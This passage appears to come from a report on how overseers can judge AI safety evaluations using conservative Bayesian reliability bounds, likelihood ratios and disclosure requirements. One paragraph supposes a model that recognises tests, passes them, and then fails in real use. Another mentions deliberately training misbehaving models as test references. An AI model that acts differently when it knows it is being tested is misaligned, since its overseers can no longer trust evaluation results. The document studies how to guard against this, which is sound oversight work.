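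This figure falls quickly as tests pass without a failure. The next table applies Bayes' rule to the worst prior for each number of tests, assuming that the tests resemble real use and that their results are independent given the failure rate.

| Tests without a failure | Highest chance of failure next time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |

A single success rules out a system that always fails, so the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about half the time. After 100 successes, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about 1% of the time. This failure rate never drops below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed the system was better than that.

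The usual objection is that the method is too pessimistic to guide decisions. Someone who doubts that a system fails only once in 1,000 uses normally suspects that it fails once in 500 or once in 100, not every time. To support a claimed failure rate of 0.1% without tests, an assessor would have to be 99.91% confident that the true rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and hardly anyone could justify that. The worst prior also changes with the number of tests, so the table doesn't show how one person's belief would change as results arrive.

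Assessors can reduce the pessimism by stating a little more of what they believe. If the same assessor is also certain that the system fails at most once in 100 uses, her figure before any tests drops from 5.1% to 0.15%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes earlier work that uses some confidence that the system has no faults. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as an assessor specifies more of her prior.

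The method assumes that tests resemble real use, which is the more serious difficulty for AI models. Suppose the assessor's 5% doubt is about a model that recognises every test, passes it, and then fails in use. After 100 successes, her doubt would rise slightly, to 5.6%, because such a model is more likely to pass them all than one that fails once in 1,000 times. The method is probably most useful to an overseer as a check on her claims, since it shows which unstated assumption her confidence depends on. As with writing probabilities down first, the argument for it is mathematical and doesn't establish that people who use it make better decisions.

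### What a report would have to disclose

An overseer can estimate the likelihood ratio better if developers and evaluators publish the right information. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards would help someone rerun a test, but getting the same score wouldn't show how an unsafe model would have scored. Reed and colleagues' checklist comes closer because it includes the question of what results would have reversed the developer's conclusion. To estimate the ratio, an overseer would need roughly the following.

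| What to disclose | What it helps her judge |
|---|---|
| Results for models already known to be safe or unsafe | How often each kind passes |
| How many tests the developer ran, and how it chose which to publish | Whether a pass could be the best of many attempts |
| Tools, prompts, effort and scoring rules | Whether a dangerous ability would have shown up |
| Overlap with earlier tests and with training data | How much of the result is new evidence |
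| Signs that the model recognised the test | Whether it would behave the same way in use |

The first row is the hardest to fill, because few models are known for certain to be safe or unsafe. Evaluators could train some models to misbehave and test those. Suppose 5 of 20 such models pass, and so do 19 of 20 models that the evaluators have good reason to think are safe. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 3.8, which raises the reviewer's trust from 90% to 97%. But with only 20 models, the true pass rate for the unsafe ones could easily be between 9% and 49%, so the right level of trust could be anywhere from just under 95% to 99%. She would also have to assume that models trained to misbehave resemble models that turn out unsafe by accident.

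The second row takes a developer almost no effort to fill in, and it can matter just as much. On the sharp test from the earlier examples, which 30% of unsafe models pass, a single pass raises the reviewer's trust to 97%. Suppose instead that the developer ran three independent versions of the test and would have announced a pass on any of them. An unsafe model then has a 66% chance of passing at least one, and the reviewer's trust should rise only to 93%. She can't make that correction unless she knows about the other two attempts.

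Pass rates and the number of attempts don't reveal the questions, so a developer could publish them even for a test on biological weapons. Readers might not use these figures, so an evaluator could also print a short table showing how confident they should be after a pass if they started at 50%, 90% or 99%. With a likelihood ratio of 3.8, their confidence should rise to 79%, 97% and 99.7%. Nobody seems to have tested such a table on overseers. It would be only as reliable as the ratio behind it, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to calculate that ratio.
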